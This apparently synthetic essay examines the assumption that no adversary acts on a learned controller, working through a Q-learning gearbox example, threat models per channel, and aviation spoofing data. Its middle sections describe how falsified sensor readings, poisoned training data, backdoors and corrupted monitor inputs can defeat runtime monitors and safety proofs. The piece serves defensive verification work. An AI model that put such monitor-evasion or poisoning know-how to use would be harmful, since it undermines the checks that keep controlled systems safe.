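# Testing the assumption that no adversary is acting on a learned controller

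## The assumption and the controllers that rest on it

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions for a physical or software system from its measurements, using a rule it acquired through training. In an automatic gearbox, for example, such a program can read how fast the car and the engine are going and decide whether to change gear. To argue that the program is safe, engineers have to make many assumptions about the road, the sensors and the training data. They also tend to assume that there is no adversary, meaning a person or program that deliberately influences the controller so that it makes mistakes. In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum, Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) stated this no-adversary assumption for one example system as "No adversarial forces are working against the algorithm" and labelled it AD3.

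### How a controller learns

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes it as a loop between an agent (the program that learns) and an environment (everything the agent interacts with). At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings, and uses it to update its state, which is its internal record of the situation. A rule called the policy turns the state into an action. The environment responds, and the loop repeats with the next observation.

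A number called the reward scores each step. Training aims at the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards,

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action that the policy chose there, and E is the average over everything chance might do. Nothing in the formula mentions safety. If the designer wants the controller to avoid something, it has to enter as a penalty, or else some other part of the system has to prevent it.

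Q-learning is one of the simpler ways to find such a policy. In its basic form the program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action: its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) has a short account of the method. The numbers can start near zero. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the program adjusts one entry:

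Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α controls how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ controls how much delayed rewards count. Suppose the entry for "shift up" is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The entry then moves to 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6 − 4) = 4.24. Under the ε-greedy rule, the program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps discovering alternatives.

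A theorem guarantees that the table converges to the best values with probability 1 if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every state. But the program computes each update from the r and s′ it receives. If a sensor reports the wrong speed, the update moves the entry towards the value of a drive that never happened, and the theorem does not protect against this.

Controllers also differ in when they stop learning. An offline learner learns only during development. Its policy then stays fixed, the same input gives the same output, and an analyst can in principle check the mapping from states to actions before release. An online learner keeps updating after deployment. Van Wesel and Goodloe see little sense in checking an online learner only once, since later updates invalidate the check, so checking has to continue while the system runs. Some controllers train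 offline first and then keep learning after deployment.

A false reading planted by an adversary can make a frozen controller act wrongly while the reading lasts. In an online learner, the same reading can also change the table, and the controller may still be acting on that change after the sensor is back to normal. Because an online learner sometimes acts at random to explore, an observer also has less reason to treat an odd gear change as a sign of trouble.

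### Four classes of assumption

Van Wesel and Goodloe want every assumption written down because violating one can invalidate all the analysis that depends on it. They sort assumptions into four classes.

Environment assumptions concern the physical surroundings, such as the objects present or the steepness of a road. Platform assumptions concern how long the system's other components last before they fail and how accurate they are while they work. Data assumptions concern the data the learner receives. The most common is that samples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no sample influences another and all come from the same distribution. The two authors concede that this is always false to some degree, because data in operation rarely has the same distribution as data in training. Data assumptions also include proximity (similar inputs have similar outputs), smoothness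 (the underlying relation has no jumps) and the absence of adversarial behaviour. Algorithm assumptions are that training can produce the desired behaviour, that the reward function is good enough, and that the learning method does not settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

These classes form a stack, with the environment at the bottom and the algorithm on top, and assumptions in one layer can depend on any layer beneath. Suppose a sensor is 95% accurate between two temperatures. On a day hotter than that range, an environment assumption has failed, and the platform assumption about accuracy may fail too. If the controller is learning from that sensor, its training data is now wrong, and convergence, which depends on the data, may also fail. A bad reading in conventional software spoils one output, but noisy training data can affect all of a learner's future output, as the two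 authors point out.

AD3 is listed as a data assumption, in the third layer, but an adversary can also act on the layers below. Someone who interferes with a speed sensor breaks a platform assumption, one layer down, and someone who alters the surroundings in a camera's view starts at the bottom layer. A sensor's accuracy figure also presupposes AD3, because it normally comes from measurements that nobody was trying to falsify. It therefore seems more accurate to treat AD3 as a condition on the whole list than as one entry in it.

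### The gearbox

The memorandum uses a deliberately simple toy example that is small enough to follow in full. A model-free Q-learner, which starts without a model of how the car responds, controls an automatic gearbox. Its state consists of the car's speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (RPM) divided by 500, and the current gear. The division presumably sorts engine speeds into bins 500 RPM wide, since a table needs a limited number of states. The controller can shift up, shift down or stay in gear, and it chooses among them by the ε-greedy rule.

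The rewards teach the controller to accelerate. It earns a large reward, divided by the time taken, when the car reaches 30 metres per second. During training, it also earns small rewards for speed before the car gets there. It receives a large penalty if the car has not reached 30 metres per second after 40 seconds, or if it takes any action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high RPM.

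The controller must meet eight requirements, R1 to R8. R3, the important one for what follows, is that the controller must not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 RPM. R4 sets a minimum of 1,000 RPM in every gear but first. R1 and R2 forbid shifting down from first gear and up from fifth, R5 and R6 forbid shifting again too quickly, and R7 and R8 require guaranteed convergence at a bounded rate. The assumptions are listed below, with the checks that the two authors propose.

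| Label | Assumption | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| AE1 | No slopes steeper than 20% | Measure with an accelerometer |
| AE2 | The car only moves forward | Measure with the speed sensor |
| AP1 | Engine and gearbox work as expected | Hard to measure; rely on fault-tolerant engineering where affordable |
| AP2 | The engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 RPM | As for AP1 |
| AP3 | Sensor readings are accurate to ±5% | As for AP1 |
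| AP4 | Sensors do not fail, from the software's point of view | As for AP1 |
| AA1 | The learning converges | Estimate from total reward or penalty over recent runs |
| AD1 | Proximity | Perhaps feasible only offline |
| AD2 | Smoothness | Perhaps feasible only offline |
| AD3 | No adversary | None |

### The missing check

The gap is in the last row, although Van Wesel and Goodloe propose two checks on single inputs that come close to filling it. One tests whether each variable lies within its assumed bounds. The other is a simple detector that tests whether the input looks anomalous compared with a predefined data set. It would catch a reading of 40,000 RPM, but a false reading that looks like ordinary driving passes both checks. Van Wesel and Goodloe present their memorandum as a survey of possible approaches, not a solution, and they expect some assumptions to be hard or even impossible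 to monitor.

The other checks do not fill the gap, because they also depend on AD3. For example, the check on AE2 uses the speed sensor, which presumably also gives the policy its speed. An adversary who controls that sensor controls both the policy's input and the check.

R3 has a subtler problem. Predicting whether a shift will over-rev the engine requires a model of how the car responds. The proposal is to learn this model during training, then verify a probabilistic version of the rule, for example that the chance of exceeding 6,000 RPM is at most 10⁻⁵. Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that this relies heavily on training conditions being representative of deployment. The model does not include an adversary who appears only after deployment, so the 10⁻⁵ bound does not apply under attack.

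Work that aims at full mathematical proof has the same difficulty. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) lists three assumptions behind existing proofs about software-controlled machines. The proofs assume a description of the state of the world, at least within some error bound, a complete model of what every agent might do, and a sufficiently accurate model of how actions change things like position and speed. An adversary can push the error past its bound, and is also an agent that the designer left out of the model.

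Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. A monitor always lets the controller brake, but lets it accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

Here m − x is the distance to the sign, v the speed, A the maximum acceleration, b the braking force (as a deceleration) and ε the longest time between two decisions (unrelated to the ε of random actions). The inequality holds exactly when the car could accelerate at A until the next decision and still stop in time. But the monitor has to check the inequality using measured values of x, m and v. If someone makes the sign appear further away than it is, the car can run past it even though the proof is correct.

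Fulton and colleagues therefore want the system to check its modelling assumptions continually while it runs. When prediction and observation disagree, they suggest that the system look for the cause, build a corrected model and derive new control logic from it. In their exploratory experiments, a version that learned the effects of its own actions found far better constraints than its designers had supplied. Revising the model seems right when the disagreement comes from a modelling mistake, but it is risky when an adversary is supplying false observations, because the adversary can then influence the new model.

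### Noise, faults and adversaries

Whether a designer can treat an adversary as another source of error and slightly widen the tolerances depends on how the error arises.

Noise is the ordinary scatter in a measurement. Its size may vary with temperature or speed, but it arises without regard to its effect on the controller. A fault is a component that no longer works as specified, such as a speed sensor stuck at zero. Faults can do more damage than noise because the error can be large and lasting. But the heat and wear that cause faults do not depend on whether the car is about to change to a lower gear, whereas an adversary chooses the error for its effect on the controller.

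Let L(x, e) be the harm that follows when the true measurement is x and the reading is x + e. For noise with distribution D, the figure that matters over many drives is the average,

E[ L(x, e) ], with e drawn from D.

For an adversary who can shift the reading by up to b, it is the maximum,

max L(x, e), over all e with |e| ≤ b.

If the noise stays within the same limit b, the maximum is at least as large as the average and can be far larger. Suppose noise produces an error that leads to a dangerous gear change about once in a million readings. An adversary who knows which error it is can cause that change on the first attempt.

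Computer security has had names for the contrast between random errors and a hostile opponent for decades. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses "Murphy's computer" for the problem of writing programs that work despite random errors and mistakes. Anderson and Needham describe the harder problem in *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper on cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which machines identify users and authenticate transactions. With a hostile opponent on the network, they write, the task is to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The protocols may involve only two to five messages, yet people were still finding errors in well-known ones years after they were published.

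One of their cases shows why ordinary use is a poor guide. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal changed the account number on his card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Random damage to a magnetic strip would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another, so the cards could have worked for years without anyone noticing the flaw.

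A similar issue arises for the gearbox in AP3. At 6,000 RPM, an accuracy of ±5% allows an error of 300 RPM either way. If the errors are independent noise centred on the true value, averaging several readings reduces them. But an adversary with the same 5% can make every reading too low, and averaging won't remove that error. The adversary can do even better by waiting until just before a downshift to lower the readings, when a low reading can be enough to send the engine past its limit.

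Redundancy has a similar weakness. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that software may treat sensor data as reliable when there are redundant sensors on board. This is reasonable for faults, because two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same time unless they share a cause. But an attacker who can falsify one sensor's reading may well be able to give the other the same false value.

AD3 may still hold for a particular gearbox. A controller in a sealed housing with no network connection may never be exposed to an adversary. Van Wesel and Goodloe expect the risk to grow as physical systems become more networked. Whether AD3 holds depends on facts outside the controller, chiefly who can access its sensors, training data and commands. AD3 as published includes none of these facts.

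## Stating who could act on the controller, and through which channel

A threat model specifies what AD3 leaves out: which channels an adversary can reach, what it knows, what it wants and how much it can change (the attack budget). A channel is a route, such as a sensor, through which something outside the controller can influence it.

With a threat model, an engineer can replace AD3 with narrower claims, at least one for each channel. For example, a technician with a test car can try to refute the claim that nobody can shift the engine-speed reading by more than 5% without opening the housing. No comparable test exists for the absence of all adversarial forces.

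### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) provide a vocabulary for such claims in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate generative AI, which produces things like text and images, from predictive AI, in which they include reinforcement learning. They classify attacks on predictive AI by the stage at which they happen and by the adversary's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

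The stage is either training or deployment. For an online learner the two overlap.

An attacker can target the system's integrity by making it work against its purpose, its availability by keeping people from using it when they need it, or its privacy by leaking information about the model or its training data. Pushing the engine past 6,000 RPM would violate integrity, and keeping the car stuck in first gear would mainly attack availability. A leaked policy could help someone plan an attack that damages the engine, even though the leak itself doesn't.

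Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Applied to the gearbox, they would look roughly like this:

| Capability | Meaning | In the gearbox |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Falsify recorded drives |
| Label limit | A restriction: the adversary cannot choose the labels of training samples | The adversary cannot alter rewards |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Rewrite entries in the table of Q values |
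| Source code control | Change the learning code or its libraries, such as the random number generator | Alter when the controller explores |
| Testing data control | Change inputs after deployment | Falsify a speed reading |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Drive an identical car and record its gear changes |

A white-box adversary knows everything about the system, while a black-box adversary knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries. A gray-box adversary is anywhere in between, and might know the model's design but not its parameters.

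Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform, meaning the machines and networks that a model runs on, to conventional cybersecurity. This is sensible for a taxonomy of machine learning attacks, but a gearbox can also fail through its platform. None of the six capabilities clearly covers changing a command between the controller and the gearbox, or sending a false input to a separate monitor. The testing data control capability also includes attacks that need very different access. An attacker has to get into the car to alter a sensor cable, but only has to stand by the road to alter what a camera sees. A physical controller therefore needs a more detailed list of capabilities.

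### The channels of a physical controller

An adversary needs access to the recorded drives, the simulator or the reward code to alter the training data or the rewards. If the controller learns online, access to a sensor in the finished car may be enough. The adversary also needs some idea of which experiences would teach the wrong behaviour. Its budget can be stated as the share of training samples it can change, but for an online Q-learner the number of false updates is more useful. If each false update pulls a table entry towards the same wrong value with learning rate α, n updates move the entry a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the way there. When α is 0.1, seven updates move it more than halfway. Access logs and records of where each sample came from can support the claim that nobody altered the data during development.

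To change the stored policy, an attacker needs write access to the controller's memory or to the process that delivers updates, and must know how the memory represents the policy. The budget for such changes can be zero, because a developer can compare the policy in the car with the verified one bit by bit. Proofs about the surrounding software can also help. Van Wesel and Goodloe mention HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to make physical systems less vulnerable to outside attack, though it did not specifically consider machine learning.

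An adversary can falsify a sensor reading at the sensor, on its cable or, if the sensor receives radio signals, from a distance. To do harm reliably, the adversary needs to know which false reading leads to a bad action and when to supply it. The limits assumed for the adversary can cover the size of the error, the number of sensors affected and the duration of the attack. The best evidence comes from people who try to tamper with the real hardware and record how far they get.

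An adversary often needs the least access to act through the physical surroundings. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on the signs. For the gearbox, the surroundings include slopes and other drivers. A budget might limit the size of a sticker, the steepness of a road or the number of cars that cooperate. Seals and passwords don't protect this channel. The evidence has to be a restriction on where the system operates, such as a fenced site, or tests in which people arrange the surroundings to make it fail.

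Actuator commands are different because the adversary needs no knowledge of the policy. It needs only the command format and access to the network between the controller and the gearbox. The adversary's budget is which commands it can insert, block or change, and how often. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that a verification system could intercept an illegal action and force the controller to choose another. This works only if nobody can insert commands after the point of interception, which a security team can test. Read literally, AD3 doesn't cover this channel, because it is about forces working "against the algorithm" and the algorithm may have chosen correctly. A further problem for an online learner is that it credits the result to the action it chose, not the one the gearbox carried out.

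The last channel is the monitor's inputs. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a verified fallback near the limits of safe operation. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint on mobile phone networks, points out that the guarantees for such designs assume the monitor's errors are zero or random. The access and knowledge an adversary needs depend on whether the monitor shares sensors with the controller. A suitable budget for the adversary is the number of monitor inputs it can falsify at once. The evidence is a wiring diagram and attempts to corrupt the inputs of both the monitor and the controller.

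### What the adversary knows

The claim that nobody outside the company knows the policy is weak for a product on sale, because anyone can buy the same car and record when it changes gear. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adversary can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories.

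Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that counted as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation methods from the research literature. In another case, a face recognition service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks and people showing images of someone else.

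These cases concern classifiers, and a controller that acts many times a second may be harder or easier to fool. They still show that "the attack would require expert knowledge" is a poor reason to accept a claim. Skill is also becoming easier to obtain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that the length of task that leading AI models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months, on a measure by the research organisation METR. A car stays on the road for many years, so an attack that requires an expert when the car is sold may not require one later.

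The cautious default is to assume that the adversary has white-box knowledge but limited access and budget. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they are analysed to test a system against the worst case. If a claim depends on secrecy, the threat model should state what is secret and who knows it.

### Measuring the budget

Let y be the list of true measurements and a the list of the adversary's changes to them, so that the controller receives y + a. Research on machine learning attacks measures the size of a in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and ℓ0 is the number of measurements changed.

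For a controller, two kinds of budget are especially useful:

|aᵢ| ≤ b for every sensor i, or

aᵢ ≠ 0 for at most q sensors.

A limit b on the size of the error suits an adversary who can only distort a reading slightly, while a limit q on the number of corrupted sensors suits one who takes over a sensor's electronics and can report any value. Al-Eryani limits the number and lets the false values be arbitrarily large. A threat model can also combine the two limits, for example by allowing any value on one sensor and errors of up to 5% on the rest.

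The gearbox shows how much can depend on the number. Suppose that in third gear the trained policy shifts down when the engine-speed reading is below 3,500 RPM, and that changing to second gear multiplies the engine speed by 1.6. If the reading is low by a fraction b of the true value, the true speed just before the shift can be as high as 3,500 / (1 − b). The engine stays within the 6,000 RPM limit of requirement R3 only if

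1.6 × 3,500 / (1 − b) ≤ 6,000,

which means that b can be at most about 6.7%. The 5% sensor error allowed by assumption AP3 gives at most about 5,895 RPM, which is safe. An error of 10% gives about 6,222 RPM and violates R3.

The 6.7% also has to cover the sensor's ordinary error. If the reading is already 5% too low, an adversary who lowers it by less than 2% more can break the requirement. If a team allows AP3 its full 5% and then separately allows the adversary another 5%, the system can fail even when both stay within their stated limits.

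This calculation shows how much error the controller can survive. The team has to establish separately how much error an adversary can cause, by examining the sensor, its cable and the people with access to them. If the team copies 6.7% into the threat model because the policy tolerates that much, the argument is circular. The claim holds when the adversary can cause less error than the controller can survive.

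### The truthful adversary

Al-Eryani describes a truthful adversary, who falsifies nothing but creates a real condition that the sensors then report correctly. In his example, a learned program balances the load between the cells of a mobile network, partly using reports from handsets. Someone who owns several handsets can cause poor reception or heavy traffic. The handsets report this accurately, and the network reacts.

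Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. The reports in Al-Eryani's example pass all these checks because they come from genuine devices and their content is true. Cryptography does not show why the reported condition arose or whether someone arranged it.

For the gearbox controller, a truthful adversary could be the driver of the car in front. By speeding up and slowing down, this driver can keep the learner's car near a speed at which the policy changes gear, without tampering with the speed sensor, the cable or the stored policy. If the controller learns online, it also trains on data that this driver has shaped, even though every sample is accurate.

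Al-Eryani distinguishes the truthful adversary from a channel adversary, who can write any value on a limited number of measurement channels, and from an infrastructure adversary, who changes the system itself, for example by compromising a base station. He argues that runtime assurance contains the truthful adversary, since the monitor still sees the real state and can switch to the fallback in time. This seems right for safety, provided that the fallback can handle the state it inherits. But someone who can push the real state to the monitor's limit can also trigger the fallback whenever they like, which may interrupt service. The argument also doesn't cover what an online learner learns in the meantime.

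He thinks that existing security work for these networks misses the problem. The industry body responsible for their security has controls against model theft, data poisoning and unauthorised access. As he reads them, these controls check whether a component is authentic, authorised, confidential or intact, but not whether a control action is right for the network's actual state. This is one author's reading of one industry's documents, but any security case that consists only of access controls is worth checking for the same gap.

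A claim about a truthful adversary must state the adversary's budget in physical units, such as how many handsets it owns, how hard it can brake or how steep a road it can choose. The claim can be quite strong for some channels. Al-Eryani contrasts handset reports with counters inside the base station that record, for example, how much of its capacity is in use. A handset owner can raise these counters by sending real traffic but cannot forge them.

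### Interference with aircraft

Aviation has some of the best evidence on how often outsiders disturb the inputs of a safety-critical system. Aircraft use satellite navigation systems such as GPS for position and time. Outsiders can jam the weak satellite signals by drowning them out, which leaves the receiver without a usable position, or spoof them by sending counterfeit signals, which makes the receiver compute a false position.

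The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a data programme with more than 300 operators. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, so the rise has slowed, though late reports may still increase that figure.

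Aircraft record these losses automatically, so the trend doesn't depend on how willing pilots are to report them. Not every loss is an attack, since IATA also lists solar storms, signal reflections and faulty television transmitters as causes. The figures probably undercount spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still report a position and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

According to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, IATA's incident database recorded 67% more jamming incidents in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more spoofing incidents. Some of this increase may come from airlines paying more attention. Spoofing is more worrying than jamming for a controller, because the false position can look normal and sometimes triggers no cockpit warning.

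A threat model also has to consider how far one false input spreads. Spoofing can affect navigation, the position an aircraft broadcasts to others, and the terrain warning system. IATA lists both false and missing "pull up" calls among the possible effects. The terrain warning system is a monitor, but it can fail at the same time as the navigation display because both rely on satellite position. The effects can also outlast the exposure. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases, so an attack budget that covers only the time spent near the transmitter would be too small.

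IATA considers military bodies the main source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation. Their operators may be targeting something else while an airliner happens to be in range. The claim "nobody can falsify this aircraft's satellite position" is false whether or not the airliner is the target, though the intent matters for blame.

IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, while its data programme recorded about 57,000 GPS losses per million flights. The two figures cover different sets of flights, but GPS losses are far more common than accidents, presumably in part because crews can fall back on inertial navigation, radio beacons and air traffic control.

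TCAS II warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on two flaws in version 7.1 and all earlier versions. The first is that radio signals with false location data can make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unnecessary instructions to the pilots. CISA knows of no mitigation for this. The second is that, with some older transponders, someone who impersonates a ground station can switch off the instructions to climb or descend. Airlines can fix this second flaw by upgrading the transponder or moving to the newer ACAS X system.

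CISA judged that both flaws can be exploited in a laboratory but are unlikely to be exploited outside one, and it had received no reports of that happening. Unlike the satellite-navigation figures, the advisory is evidence of what is possible rather than how often it happens. An engineer could defend the statement "nobody is known to have sent TCAS II a false aircraft position in service", with a date attached, but not "nobody can send TCAS II a false aircraft position".

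These attacks act on inputs, so they do not require the receiver to contain a learned component. A conventional program that trusts a false position is just as wrong as a learned one. Claims about a learned controller's sensors can therefore draw on decades of ordinary security experience, but replacing the learned part with hand-written code would not make those claims true.

### What laws and standards require

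Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These three attacks correspond fairly well to the claims about training, the stored policy and sensors. The article covers the truthful adversary less clearly, because such an adversary may not exploit a vulnerability in the usual sense.

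An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 15 does not bind cars and aircraft directly, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes AI rules under the separate vehicle and aviation laws.

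The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 with its proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA's 2024 concept paper, part of the same work, asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. The paper focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, so a controller that learns by trial and error would need further guidance.

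The car industry splits this work between two standards. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise without an attack or a broken component, such as when a sensor works as designed but cannot cope with fog. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. Both safety and security teams could overlook the driver in front who keeps the gearbox near its shifting speed, because the security team may see no compromised component and the safety team may treat the braking as ordinary traffic. A named person therefore has to be responsible for the claim that no adversary is acting on the controller.

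Safety work on machine learning has often left out security. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) brought together experts from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales to identify obstacles to certification. Their white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, covers only offline supervised learning and excludes cybersecurity. Those limits were a reasonable way to make the problem manageable, but a team that follows such guidance has not yet produced any evidence for AD3.

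### AD3 rewritten for the gearbox

The table below replaces AD3 for a version of the gearbox that stops learning before release. Its numbers come from the illustrative downshift above, and a real team would have to measure its own.

| Channel | Claim | Access and knowledge an attack needs | Attack budget | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward | Nobody outside the team altered the recorded drives or the reward code | Write access to the data or simulator; some knowledge of the reward | No altered samples | Access logs, record of each sample's origin |
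| Stored policy | The table in the car is the one the team verified, and it does not change in use | Write access to memory or updates; layout of the table | No altered entries | Signature check at every start, comparison after test drives |
| Sensors | Nobody can make the engine-speed reading more than 6.7% too low, honest error included | Contact with the sensor or cable; the speed at which the policy shifts down | 6.7% of the true value | Tampering tests on a real car |
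| Surroundings and other drivers | No road or traffic within the stated limits leads to more than 6,000 RPM | Another car nearby; patience to observe the gear changes | Slopes up to 20%; a stated limit on braking and number of cars | Track tests in which other drivers try to cause a failure |
| Actuator commands | Only the controller can order a gear change | Access to the car's internal network; command format, but not the policy | No inserted, blocked or altered commands | Attempts by a security team to insert and block commands |
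| Monitor's inputs | Nobody who falsifies the policy's engine-speed reading can also falsify the monitor's | Access to both sensors; the monitor's threshold | One of the two sensors | Wiring diagram, attempts to corrupt both |

The safety argument depends on every row being true, because an adversary needs only one false row. There are exceptions, such as the backdoor attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which a pattern planted during training causes a mistake when it appears later in the input. These attacks usually require control of both the training data and the later inputs, so good evidence for either row helps against them. An adversary who controls the source code can avoid this requirement.

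Some rows will have no evidence when the team first fills in the table. The accurate entry for those rows is "assumed", with the name of the person who accepted the risk. The team can also fill in the rows that take the least effort first. Checking a signature is easy, while track tests with hostile drivers take much more work and can never cover every manoeuvre.

Each claim also needs a list of changes that would require it to be reviewed again. If the manufacturer later adds a phone app that can reach the car's internal network, the evidence for the row on actuator commands is no longer valid, even though nobody has changed the learned controller.

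## Why success in ordinary tests does not cover an adversary

A controller's test record is usually the first evidence a team has. Most of these tests are benign, which means that nobody chose the errors and conditions to cause failure. They can give a good estimate of how often the controller fails by chance, but almost no information about how often an adversary could make it fail. Researchers have made controllers with excellent records fail nearly every time. So even if a gearbox has changed gear thousands of times without trouble, that record gives little support for the claims about sensors and traffic that replaced AD3.

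### Averages and worst cases

The contrast between the average and the maximum harm from a single false reading carries over to whole runs. Let w stand for everything that chance decides in one run, such as the road, the traffic and the sensor noise, and let a be the adversary's changes. F(w, a) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A benign test draws runs from some distribution D, with no adversary, and estimates the average failure rate

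p = E[ F(w, 0) ], with w drawn from D.

For a threat model with attack budget B, the team needs a different number, which is the share of runs that some attack within the budget can spoil:

p_B = E[ max F(w, a) over all a in B ], with w drawn from D.

This adversary knows w before choosing a, and is the best-informed one the budget allows. Doing nothing is always within the budget, so p_B is at least p. Nothing else about p_B follows from p alone.

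Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, describe the same gap in terms of bounds. Testers who find n inputs that cause a failure know that at least n such inputs exist, but for security they would need to know that at most some small number exist. Testing on crafted inputs is better than testing on natural ones, but it has the same limit, because an attacker can send inputs that the testers did not try. A model that resists a quick method of crafting inputs may still fail against a slower and more thorough one.

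### The rule of three

A test without failures does provide an upper bound of one kind. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a team that sees no failure in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After 1,000 clean upshifts, the bound is 0.3%. To support the figure of 10⁻⁵ that van Wesel and Goodloe use as an example for over-revving, the team would need about 300,000 clean upshifts.

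The p in this derivation is the failure rate over D, the distribution that the trials came from. If the team tested on dry roads, the bound does not apply to ice. It does not apply to an adversary either, because the adversary's readings do not come from D. More trials from D do not help. A million upshifts without a failure bound p at about three in a million, but p_B can still be 1.

Ice is the easier problem because the team can add icy roads to the test and calculate a new bound. An adversary can study the finished policy, including any changes the team made after testing, before choosing an attack, so testers have no fixed distribution of attacks from which to draw a fair sample.

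### The gearbox under test

The gearbox example, with invented numbers, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the policy shifts up when the measured engine speed reaches 5,750 RPM, the true speed rises by 50 RPM between readings, and requirement R3 forbids speeds above 6,000 RPM. The sensor meets assumption AP3, so each reading is within 5% of the true value. Within that range, every size of error is equally likely, and each error is independent of the others.

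Up to 5,450 RPM, even the largest error cannot lift the reading to 5,750, so the policy never shifts. To pass 6,000 RPM, the engine then has to get through eleven readings in a row, at 5,500, 5,550 and so on up to 6,000, all of which come out below 5,750. At a true speed of s, the chance of this for a single reading is

(5,750/s − 0.95) / 0.1.

That gives about 95% at 5,500 RPM, 50% at 5,750 and 8% at 6,000. Multiplying all eleven chances gives about 0.000057, so roughly one upshift in 17,000 comes too late.

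A team that tests 1,000 upshifts has a 0.999943¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 94%, chance of seeing no violation. If it sees none, it will use the rule of three to report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. That bound is correct, since the true rate is about fifty times lower.

Now suppose an adversary holds the reading 5% below the true speed. At 6,000 RPM the policy receives 5,700 and waits, and the engine exceeds its limit on every upshift. No single reading violates AP3, because AP3 only limits the size of each error. But the errors are now all in the same direction. An error of 4.2% would be enough, since it turns 6,000 into 5,748.

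Controlling only some of the readings is also enough to do a lot of damage:

| Readings that the adversary holds 5% low | Chance that the engine passes 6,000 RPM |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 17,000 |
| The last 3 (5,900 to 6,000 RPM) | About 1 in 59 |
| The last 6 (5,750 to 6,000 RPM) | About 1 in 4 |
| All 11 (5,500 to 6,000 RPM) | Every time |

Three well-timed readings make the violation about 300 times more likely.

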